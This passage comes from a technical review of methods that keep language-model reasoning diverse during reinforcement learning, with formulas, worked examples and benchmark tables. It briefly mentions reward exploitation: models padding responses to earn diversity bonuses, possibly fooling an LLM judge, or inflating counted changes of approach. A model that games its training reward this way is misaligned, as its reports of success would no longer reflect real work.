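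DIVER caps the diversity score, multiplies it by a weight that shrinks during training, and adds the result to the reward of correct paths. Hu and colleagues also tested giving this bonus to all paths, or only to wrong ones. In both cases, the model wrote longer and longer responses and test accuracy dropped sharply. A long response has more room for text that no other response contains, and on a hard problem a model can produce a different response much more easily than a correct one. A length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy was still poor. Only the version that limited the bonus to correct paths worked well.

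Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that the bonus cannot change which policies are optimal, but the theorem doesn't fit the reward they use. The bonuses along a path add up to the finished path's diversity score, so two correct paths can end with different totals, and a policy maximizes the reward by generating the more distinctive one. The method instead protects accuracy by giving wrong paths no reward, however unusual they are.

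The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and compared DIVER with three other methods for encouraging exploration. The tests outside mathematics were ARC-c, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are sets of science and general knowledge questions.

| Average single-attempt accuracy (%) | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 40.7 | 55.2 |
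| Covariance method | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k Training | 41.5 | 55.3 |
| DIVER, textual | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| DIVER, equational | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Measuring diversity by comparing equations helped more in mathematics, while comparing wording helped more elsewhere. DIVER's gains over Clip-Higher were similar on three other models, at 1.5 to 1.7 points in mathematics and 1.3 to 1.9 points outside it.

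The evidence for DIVER is weaker at large k. It led the covariance method by 6.7 points on AIME 2025 at 32 attempts, and led the runner-up by the same margin on AIME 2024 at 1,024 attempts, but each lead amounts to two problems. On the much larger OlympiadBench, it led Clip-Higher by 2.1 points at 32 attempts.

### A small bonus with a large effect

*DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) averages an equation score like DIVER's with a score based on embeddings, lists of numbers that a small text-encoding model produces to represent meaning. The bonus again goes only to correct paths and is at most a thousandth of the reward for a right answer.

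Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, even this small bonus can be decisive. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and seven have a diversity score of 0.2 while one has 0.6. The seven get a reward of 1.0002 and the other gets 1.0006. The difference is only 0.0004, but the standard deviation is also small, so the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if one path were correct and seven were wrong. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, however, the bonus changes the advantages by well under 1%.

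The bonus therefore acts almost entirely on problems the model already gets right every time. Wan and colleagues intend it to restore the signal that GRPO lacks on these problems. It's an open question whether that signal helps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that the damage to coverage came from training on nearly solved problems, but those updates reinforced whatever the model usually wrote, while the bonus pushes it towards less common solutions. DIVER adds its bonus at the same stage, so shrinking the bonus over time does not weaken its effect in groups where every answer is correct.

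DSDR has a second part, which encourages the model to keep its token choices varied along correct paths, most strongly on the most distinctive ones. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.4 | 31.9 |
| GRPO | 29.7 | 39.6 |
| DAPO | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| DSDR, difference bonus only | 34.9 | 41.2 |
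| DSDR, token entropy only | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| DSDR, both | 36.8 | 46.8 |

The difference bonus produced most of the gain on the smaller model but little of it on the larger one, where token entropy mattered more. This reversal may be noise, since the two AIME sets, which total 60 problems, account for about 5.4 points of the lead over DAPO on the 4B model. Wan and colleagues also report higher pass@k than both DAPO and the starting model at every k up to 64. Training collapsed when the entropy term was too strong.

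### More measured variety, no more solved problems

Higher diversity scores do not always lead to better results. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) changes which of the model's own solutions it trains on and keeps the reward the same. It uses DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers for up to six rounds. It keeps solutions from all earlier rounds, discards outliers, and then repeatedly adds whichever solution makes the chosen set most varied. It discards outliers because choosing for variety alone lowered accuracy.

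With 50 samples per problem on MATH, DIVE raised Mistral 7B's embedding diversity among correct solutions from 0.228 to 0.273. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 18.6% to 19.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts fell from 60.6% to 58.6%. On GSM8K, diversity rose by 43% while both accuracy scores moved by less than half a point, although the 50-attempt score, at 97.5%, had little room to rise. Qin and colleagues present this as more variety without a loss of quality. It is a negative result for anyone who wants more problems solved, because the solutions became measurably more different without reaching problems the ordinary loop could not.

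Rewarding rare final answers is one way to look for new successes directly. Outcome-based exploration, from Song, Kempe and Munos, gives a bonus that shrinks as the model repeats an answer. Counting answers takes almost no computation, and a model can't earn the bonus by rewording or padding its solution. But on a typical mathematics problem, all correct paths end in the same answer, so the bonus can't distinguish between correct methods, such as counting all the cups and counting per box. It is mainly useful on unsolved problems, where it discourages the model from repeating a wrong answer.

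This means paying for some wrong paths, and the right size for the bonus then depends on the problem. If the bonus is λ times a diversity score d between 0 and 1, a wrong path gets a positive advantage only when

d > average d + p/λ

where p is the success rate. With λ = 0.5, no wrong path can qualify once p reaches 0.5. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, derive this condition to argue that an added bonus stops encouraging exploration as the model improves. That may be desirable, since exploration matters less on problems the model usually solves, but a single λ has to suit every problem in the set.

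### Scoring attempts as a set

Training for pass@k gives a set of n attempts a score of 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise. The average score of a set is therefore pass@n, or 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single attempt is correct. An attempt's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

A set with a correct path in it always scores 1, so a correct path's credit is

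1 − [1 − (1 − p)^n] = (1 − p)^n

A set with a known wrong path in it depends on the other n − 1 attempts, so a wrong path's credit is

[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)] − [1 − (1 − p)^n] = −p(1 − p)^(n−1)

On a problem with success rate p, ordinary training gives a correct answer a credit of 1 − p and an incorrect answer a credit of −p. The new objective multiplies both credits by (1 − p)^(n−1), which is the slope of pass@n with respect to p, divided by n. This changes only how much each problem counts. With n = 4, updates are multiplied by 0.73 on a problem with a 10% success rate, by 0.125 at 50% and by 0.001 at 90%.

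Two correct paths to the same problem always get equal credit, however different they are. Any benefit to variety has to come indirectly, from training less on easy problems. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that variety in wording and equations still declined during their run of Pass@k Training.

In practice, the software forms sets from the rollouts it already has. With eight rollouts and sets of four, a success gets a credit of +0.5 if it is the only one, and +0.014 if four of the eight rollouts are correct. With five or more successes, every set contains at least one, so all credits are zero. Pass@k Training also divides by the standard deviation of the set scores, which partly undoes the reweighting, but the zero credits stay zero.

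Head-to-head tests of this objective disagree. When Gai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model with sets of four, pass@64 rose slightly but pass@1 fell, and training on Countdown collapsed. They blame the objective's zero credit for correct solutions, which makes updates noisier. The drop in pass@1 also fits the interference between problems that Barakat and colleagues describe. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, however, Pass@k Training slightly beat Clip-Higher on single attempts. Both groups were testing a competitor to their own method.

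### Poly-EPO

Set reinforcement learning is the general version of this idea, in which developers can choose any score for a set. Poly-EPO's score rewards accuracy and variety of method together:

score = (share of attempts that are correct) × (number of different strategies / n)

A language model acting as judge reads all the rollouts for a problem and groups them by strategy. The software then scores every set of n rollouts and gives each rollout the average score of the sets that include it, minus the overall average.

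Take the same four attempts at the cups problem and sets of two. The wrong path also starts by counting all the cups, so the judge puts it with the common solution:

| Pair | Share correct | Strategies / 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common + common | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Common + per box (two such pairs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common + wrong (two such pairs) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Per box + wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

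The six pairs average 0.583. Pairs that include the per-box solution average 0.833, so its credit is the difference, +0.25. The wrong path's credit is −0.25, and the two common solutions get zero. GRPO would give all three correct paths the same positive advantage.

A wrong path can also earn positive credit, which never happens with a pass@k objective. Suppose seven of eight rollouts solve a problem in the same way, and the eighth fails with a different strategy. Sets of four that include the failure score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the others score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The failure gets +0.063 and each correct path gets −0.009, so training makes the wrong path more likely. Orney and colleagues want this, because a new strategy often fails before it works. But on a problem with only one workable method, rewarding the failure lowers accuracy.

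They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems with eight rollouts each, and used a related 4B model as the judge. The baselines were GRPO and GRPO+DIV, which used the same judge but added a bonus to each path's reward that was larger when fewer rollouts shared its strategy. The number of different strategies among correct rollouts eventually fell with GRPO, stayed roughly constant with GRPO+DIV and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. GRPO+DIV and Poly-EPO solved more of the training problems than GRPO for much of the run.

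On new problems, the starting model overtook both baselines with as few as 32 attempts. Poly-EPO kept improving as the number of attempts (k) grew, with gains in pass@k of up to 20%. It also matched or beat the baselines under majority voting, so the added variety did not make the most common answer less accurate.

The comparison with GRPO+DIV is useful because both methods used the same judge, so the difference lies in how they turned its groupings into rewards. But GRPO+DIV also gave its bonus to wrong paths, an approach that failed for DIVER. The experiment therefore doesn't show that scoring sets works better than giving a bonus only to correct paths.

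Because the judge assesses strategies instead of wording, simple padding doesn't help, but Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to fool the judge. Their tests on tasks with unlimited solutions partly avoid this problem. In one, the model had to find any pair of numbers that satisfied an equation, and the software could compare the pairs directly. GRPO settled on one successful strategy in these tasks, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many.

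### Variety inside one attempt

Some models split their reasoning into parallel branches within a single attempt and then combine the results. These branches can also become nearly identical. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 1,156 pairs of branches from one such system, Parallel-R1, and 62% of the pairs scored at least 0.9 for similarity.

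Their remedy is a small bonus when two branches begin with different tokens. The bonus applies in only two of every ten training steps, which limits how much the model can optimize for it. It is easy to exploit, since "First" and "Let" can both begin the same method, and Qian and colleagues say that a different opening does not guarantee a different strategy. Even so, it worked better than a bonus based on word overlap between whole branches, which lowered the average score below that of Parallel-R1.

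In contrast, DIVER found that comparing complete responses worked better than comparing only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens. The results could both be right because the settings differ. Branches continue the same half-finished argument, so their first words may determine the direction each takes, while separate attempts often begin by restating the question.

The branching model, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 18.5% on AIME 2025 with one attempt, compared with 16.0% for GRPO and 18.3% for Parallel-R1. With 256 attempts, it scored 57.0%, compared with 56.0% for GRPO and 50.9% for Parallel-R1. The bonus seems to have restored the coverage that parallel branches had reduced, but not to have raised it much beyond GRPO's.

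*Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiScO, a method that rewards changes of approach within an ordinary reasoning path. DiScO first fine-tunes the model on 840 examples to mark each change of approach and each candidate answer. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the number of changes and candidate answers, with extra reward for different candidates and for correct ones.

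On paper, this reward is badly balanced, because a correct final answer earns 2, while a path with 20 changes of approach and 15 different wrong candidates earns 6.5 without reaching the correct answer. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this much, since its outputs grew by only 7% to 14%, and two human annotators judged 83% of the marked changes of approach in a sample to be real. However, Liang and colleagues used checkpoints from roughly halfway through training, when accuracy peaked, so the reward may have become less helpful later.

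### Cost, model size and other subjects

Most of these rewards take little compute compared with generating the rollouts. The main exception is the judge, which has to process every attempt. Long reasoning paths make judging slower and harder to do well.

| Method | Extra work during training | Model sizes | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-GRPO | Almost none, as GRPO already computes the probabilities | 1.5B–8B | Mathematics and Countdown |
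| DIVER | Comparing text or equations | 1.5B–8B | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |
| DSDR | Running a small text encoder | 1.5B–4B | Mathematics |
| Poly-EPO | A judge reads all rollouts for each problem | 1.7B–4B | Mathematics |
| Branch openings | Comparing one token, after training on the branch format | 4B | Mathematics, code, general knowledge |
| DiScO | Counting markers, after training on annotated paths | 7B and 32B | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |

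DiScO's 32B results are the only ones here from a model larger than 8B. The starting model, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 85.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO raised this to 85.9%, and DiScO raised it to 88.2%. But DiScO's score includes a test-time change that cuts text from attempts that run out of space so that they can continue. Without this change, it averaged 87.4%, 1.5 points above GRPO. Compared with the starting model, it solved two more problems on each of two AIME sets but dropped from 93.4% to 91.4% on MATH-500.

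The gain was larger at 7 billion parameters, where DiScO scored 78.3% without the test-time change, against 73.0% for GRPO after ordinary fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues also report a much lower score for DIVER than for DiScO at this size. However, the DIVER model appears to have started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the gap is weak evidence about how the two rewards compare.

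Gains outside mathematics are best supported for smaller models. DIVER trained only on mathematics and still improved on science and general knowledge questions. The branching model scored 69.5% on HumanEval and GRPO scored 61.0%, but Parallel-R1 reached 67.1%, so most of the improvement came from branching itself. Without the test-time change, the 32B DiScO model did slightly worse than its starting model on all three benchmarks outside mathematics, including GPQA, where its score fell from 62.1% to 60.5%.

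## Branching, replay and other sources of new paths

A reward for variety can only favour paths the model has already sampled. Other methods change which paths the model samples, by restarting it partway through a path, training it again on stored solutions, or altering its prompt, weights or hidden states. Which of these can help depends partly on where in a path the model stops producing alternatives.

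### Starting a method and finishing it

A model can lose a solution method because it no longer starts solutions that way, or because it starts them but can't finish. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* separates these two causes using Countdown, a number game in which a program can list every possible solution. The paper groups solutions by their first number and operation. For example, when making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, one group starts with "4 ×" and another with "5 −". The model's chance of solving a problem through a given group is its chance of starting in that group times its chance of finishing from there.

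The main run trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The share of all possible solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

The researchers then supplied only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, the model completed a valid solution in the chosen group 21.2% of the time with the opening and 1.8% without it. At step 50, the rate with the opening was 11.3%, so the model became better at finishing these solutions while becoming less likely to start them. The model had used 28 of the groups at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given the opening, the step-275 model completed solutions in these groups 52.9% of the time.

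In a second run, with GRPO, the opening had a smaller effect, raising completion from 10.4% to 18.8%. Countdown also exaggerates the importance of the opening, because only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain after it. On longer problems, the researchers gave trained models first calculations that the models had used before training but no longer used. The trained models then reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500. These rates are high, but the models already do well on these benchmarks.

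Telling the step-275 model to use a different method increased the share of solutions found over 64 attempts by only 1.4 points, and raising the temperature to 1.0 increased it by only 1.6. Averaging some of the model's later layers with those from step 50 increased it by 4.1 points without lowering pass@1.

### Training data that shows a choice without its reason

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces the narrowing to "forks in the road", points where the training data shows one choice but not the reason for it. In its test problem, a list of equations forms two chains from one variable, and the task is to find the value at the end of one chain. A model working forwards has to pick a chain in its first step, before it has written anything that shows which is right. A model working in reverse starts from the target and substitutes backwards,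 so it never has to choose between chains.

They fine-tuned two models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on either forward or reverse solutions. With reverse solutions, pass@k quickly became nearly perfect and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. The models had become confident about which chain to follow even when they were wrong, and reordering the equations could change their choice. A model that picks between two chains at random will almost certainly try both in 32 attempts, but extra attempts don't help a model that always picks the same one.

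Starting each solution with a line that traces the target's dependencies prevented the decline. The smaller model finished at 93% with one attempt and 100% with 32. The added line contains the search that the forward solution had skipped, so the model no longer has to guess. GRPO also reduced coverage with forward solutions but not with reverse ones.

Real problems often have several good methods, and the data may give no reason to prefer one. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on GSM8K solutions that were half ordinary text and half Python. Pass@k at large k eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but fell only slightly when each came with both, although the overall mix was the same. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* reports a similar benefit on Countdown, where a model fine-tuned on one solution per problem found 47.1% of possible solutions and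 a model fine-tuned on eight found 76.6%. A program supplied the training solutions in that case, whereas a self-training loop can keep several solutions to a problem only if the model writes them.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to recover lost solutions by making the model start from one of its eight most likely first tokens, picked at random. This beat a higher temperature early in fine-tuning, but there was little difference by the eighth epoch. With 64 attempts, the smaller model scored 91% with random first tokens and 90% at a temperature of 1.3, while the larger model scored 79% and 80%, respectively.

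### Growing a tree of attempts

Tree search reuses the beginning of a path and samples new continuations from it. Systems such as Microsoft's rStar-Math (2025) used it to generate solutions for rounds of fine-tuning. Using tree search within reinforcement learning is newer, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as a largely open area.

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) introduces DATPO, a method that builds larger trees of reasoning paths for harder problems. The model first writes a few complete attempts at a problem. If a share V of them are correct, DATPO picks K(1 − V) places to branch in each attempt and samples B(1 − V) continuations from each place, where K and B are fixed maximums and both results are rounded up. The branches start at the sentences where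 the model's token choices were most uncertain on average.

Suppose K = 1 and B = 3, and the model makes two attempts at the cups problem. One begins "4 × 3 = 12 cups" and ends in 11. The other begins "4 + 3 = 7 cups" and ends in 6. Both are wrong, so GRPO would get no training signal from them. DATPO samples three more endings for each beginning. One ending after "12 cups" subtracts the 4 cracked cups and reaches 8, the correct answer, and the other five endings are wrong.

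The value of a partial path is the share of its endings that are correct. This is 1/4 after "12 cups", 0 after "7 cups" and 1/8 at the start of the problem. Each block of text between branching points then gets the advantage

A = reward + value at the end of the block − value at its start

Only the last block in a path can earn a reward, and the value after it is zero.

| Block | Reward | Value at end | Value at start | Advantage |
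|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 = 12 cups" | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | +0.125 |
| Its correct ending | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | +0.75 |
| Each of its three wrong endings | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| "4 + 3 = 7 cups" | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | −0.125 |
| Each of its four wrong endings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training now favours "4 × 3 = 12 cups", although the attempt that introduced it failed. With eight separate rollouts, GRPO would penalize that step in every wrong path that contained it. DATPO also gives a bonus to blocks that have a positive advantage and differ in meaning from the other continuations at the same branch.

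Branching saves tokens because the continuations share a beginning. *R²-Searcher* (2026), which uses trees to train search agents, calculates that a branch from a random point uses about half as many tokens as a full attempt. One full attempt plus two branches therefore gives three finished paths for about the same number of tokens as two full attempts. Paths with the same beginning are less varied than independent ones, but Yu and colleagues found that trees still solved problems more often than independent sampling at equal token counts.

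They then trained two models on MATH and tested them on five benchmarks. "Several attempts" in the table means eight on MATH-500 and 64 on the four smaller sets.

| Average score (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, one attempt | Several attempts | Qwen3-4B, one attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.6 | 37.3 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| GRPO | 20.7 | 48.2 | 30.1 | 58.3 |
| TreeRL | 21.7 | 46.1 | 30.3 | 56.7 |
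| DATPO | 22.4 | 54.9 | 31.3 | 60.4 |

TreeRL, an earlier method that branches at uncertain tokens, did worse than GRPO on both models when each method had several attempts at a problem, so branching alone doesn't guarantee better coverage. DATPO did better, but nearly all of its 2.1-point lead over GRPO on Qwen3-4B comes from three AIME sets with 30 problems each.

Another way to choose branching points is to check where the model's expected answer changes. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) interrupts a finished path at up to 16 line breaks, adds "So the final answer is" and reads the probabilities of the next token. It then branches just before the step that changed those probabilities most. Uncertainty about wording has little effect on this measure, but it can lead other rules to place branches where the answer is already settled. The checks take about 1% of the computation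 in a training step on mathematics. With four attempts and two branches from each, the method beat the best other rule for placing branches by an average of 2.6 points in mathematics on OLMo-3-7B. The trees compared were the same size, so this result shows the benefit of better branching points but not whether trees are better than independent attempts.

These trees find correct paths sooner, but every continuation is an ordinary sample from the model, so they find only paths it could have written without a tree. A branch in the middle also keeps the original opening, so if the model no longer starts solutions with a particular method, only a fresh attempt or a branch at the beginning can bring that method back. Restarting a failed path with a hint, as Self-Steered Reasoner does, is different because the hint changes the probabilities of what comes next.

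### Replaying earlier solutions

Replay trains the model on solutions it may no longer write. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) first simulated how often a lost method returns. Their simulation had 300 possible outputs, including two groups of correct ones. In 832 of 900 runs, one of the correct groups became so rare that an update would sample it less than once on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within 200 more updates. Recovery is probably rarer in this simulation than in a language model, because each output had its own raw score.

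Their method, TAR, starts by sampling 128 solutions per training problem from the starting model. It keeps up to three correct ones that differ most in meaning. During GRPO, it also fine-tunes on these stored solutions, but only on those that have become less likely. The weight on a solution is

max(1 − e^(−b), 0)

where b is the average drop in the log-probability of its tokens. If the typical token has kept 95% of its original probability, the weight is 0.05. This is a gentle correction, since a 200-token path would by then be almost 30,000 times less likely as a whole. A stronger version, which applied the full weight after any drop, kept the model close to its start and lowered pass@1 from 41.2% to 39.3%.

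| Average over six mathematics benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, pass@1 | pass@8 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 37.9 | 60.2 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7 | 45.3 | 37.6 | 59.3 |
| TAR | 24.9 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 61.1 |

About half of TAR's 3.3-point lead over GRPO at pass@1 on the larger model comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. Eight attempts are also too few to show much about rare solutions.

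Li and colleagues tested retention more directly by counting a correct solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. With TAR, the model forgot only 0% to 4% of correct solutions, and TAR also helped it retain solutions outside the stored set. The measure is strict for long solutions, which could count as forgotten after a small change in wording.

Replay can restore a path that the current model would no longer sample, but it doesn't discover new ones. A solution that the starting model produces with a probability of one in a thousand has an 88% chance of being absent from the 128 initial samples, and a problem that the starting model never solves contributes no paths to replay.

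### Asking for a different solution

A model can also look for new paths by reading its earlier attempt and trying something else. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, present ExIt, a method that turns earlier attempts into new training tasks by showing the model an attempt and asking for an improvement. Some prompts also ask the new solution to differ substantially from the old one, which they call self-divergence. ExIt prioritises attempts from tasks with a wide spread of rewards, where the model still has something to learn.

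A revision is rewarded according to how much it improves on the earlier attempt. Answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so a different solution gets no reward if the earlier one was already correct. Self-divergence can reward abandoning a failed approach, but not finding a second correct method.

Jiang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the average and standard deviation of three training runs, tested after 16 revisions. The mathematics model was Llama 3.2 3B, and the machine-learning model was a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

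| Score (%) | Mathematics | Machine-learning engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.7 ± 0.4 | 48.0 ± 0.7 |
| Adding task selection | 18.8 ± 0.7 | 53.0 ± 9.7 |
| Adding self-improvement | 19.6 ± 0.7 | 47.8 ± 2.5 |
| Adding self-divergence | 20.1 ± 0.7 | 57.3 ± 7.3 |
| Adding a diversity bonus (full ExIt) | 20.4 ± 0.5 | 58.6 ± 2.5 |

The full method did better than GRPO in both mathematics and machine learning, but the separate effect of self-divergence is uncertain. Self-divergence added half a point in mathematics, which is less than the variation between runs. It added much more in machine learning, but runs also varied much more there. Prompting for divergence raised the average distance between the starting programs in the training tasks only from 0.10 to 0.11.

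Putting an earlier attempt in the prompt changes the probability of everything the model writes next, so it could lead the model to paths it would almost never write from the problem alone. These accuracy scores don't show how often that happens. In the Countdown experiment, asking the model for a different method had little effect, though that model hadn't been trained on such requests.

### Changing the weights at random

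Evolution strategies explore by changing the model instead of its token choices. The software makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to the weights of each copy, and has the copies attempt problems. If ε_i is the random change to copy i and z_i is its reward after standardizing across the copies, the update to the original weights θ is

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) Σ z_i ε_i

where N is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The weights move towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. This needs no gradients, which saves memory.

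Copies of a model can solve more problems between them if they have different strengths. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time, one attempt from each has a 91% chance of producing at least one success. Two attempts from a single model with a 50% success rate have a 75% chance. Training ends with one model, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this model can keep some of the advantage if its success rates stay close enough to those of a mixture that favours the better copies.

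They compared evolution strategies with GRPO at equal computation, using 32 altered copies against eight GRPO rollouts per problem. Three models trained on GSM8K, and these are their averages on six benchmarks:

| pass@1 / pass@32 (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.0 / 80.2 | 44.1 / 78.6 | 60.1 / 83.0 |
| GRPO | 42.9 / 79.9 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 |
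| Evolution strategies | 41.5 / 80.9 | 45.9 / 80.4 | 59.6 / 83.1 |

Evolution strategies had the best pass@32 every time, while GRPO finished below the starting model. However, two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, where more varied guessing raises pass@32. Without those two, evolution strategies beat the starting model by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. They also improved pass@1 less than GRPO did, and the 7B model got slightly worse. Evolution strategies may therefore preserve coverage partly because they change the model's behaviour less, even though they moved the weights over 40 times farther than GRPO did. Ba and colleagues found that most of those weight changes had little effect on performance.

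Training with evolution strategies first and GRPO second seemed promising on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model reached 52.3% at pass@1 and 79.2% at pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.9% and 78.0% for GRPO alone. But the same order lowered Llama's pass@32 to 76.5%, below its score with GRPO alone.

In principle, an altered copy of the model can write a solution that the original would almost never sample. The evidence shows only slightly better coverage at 32 attempts, which is too few to establish that the solutions are new.

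### Steering hidden states

In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) push a model towards useful next steps by altering its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They took uncertain points from the model's solutions to 200 problems and sampled 32 possible next steps at each point. A language model judged which steps made progress. The difference between the hidden states of useful and unhelpful steps gave a direction to push in. When the model later reaches a similar uncertain point, the software picks one of the stored directions at random and adds it to the hidden state.

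With four attempts per problem, steering raised Qwen3-4B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 72.4% to 79.8%. Three of those benchmarks are small, but the score on the larger OlympiadBench also rose, from 83.4% to 86.4%. The unsteered model might have solved the same extra problems with more attempts, so these results are evidence that steering finds solutions in fewer attempts. Zhang and colleagues steer the model only while it answers problems and do not train it on the resulting paths. Training on them would show whether the model can learn to take those steps without steering.
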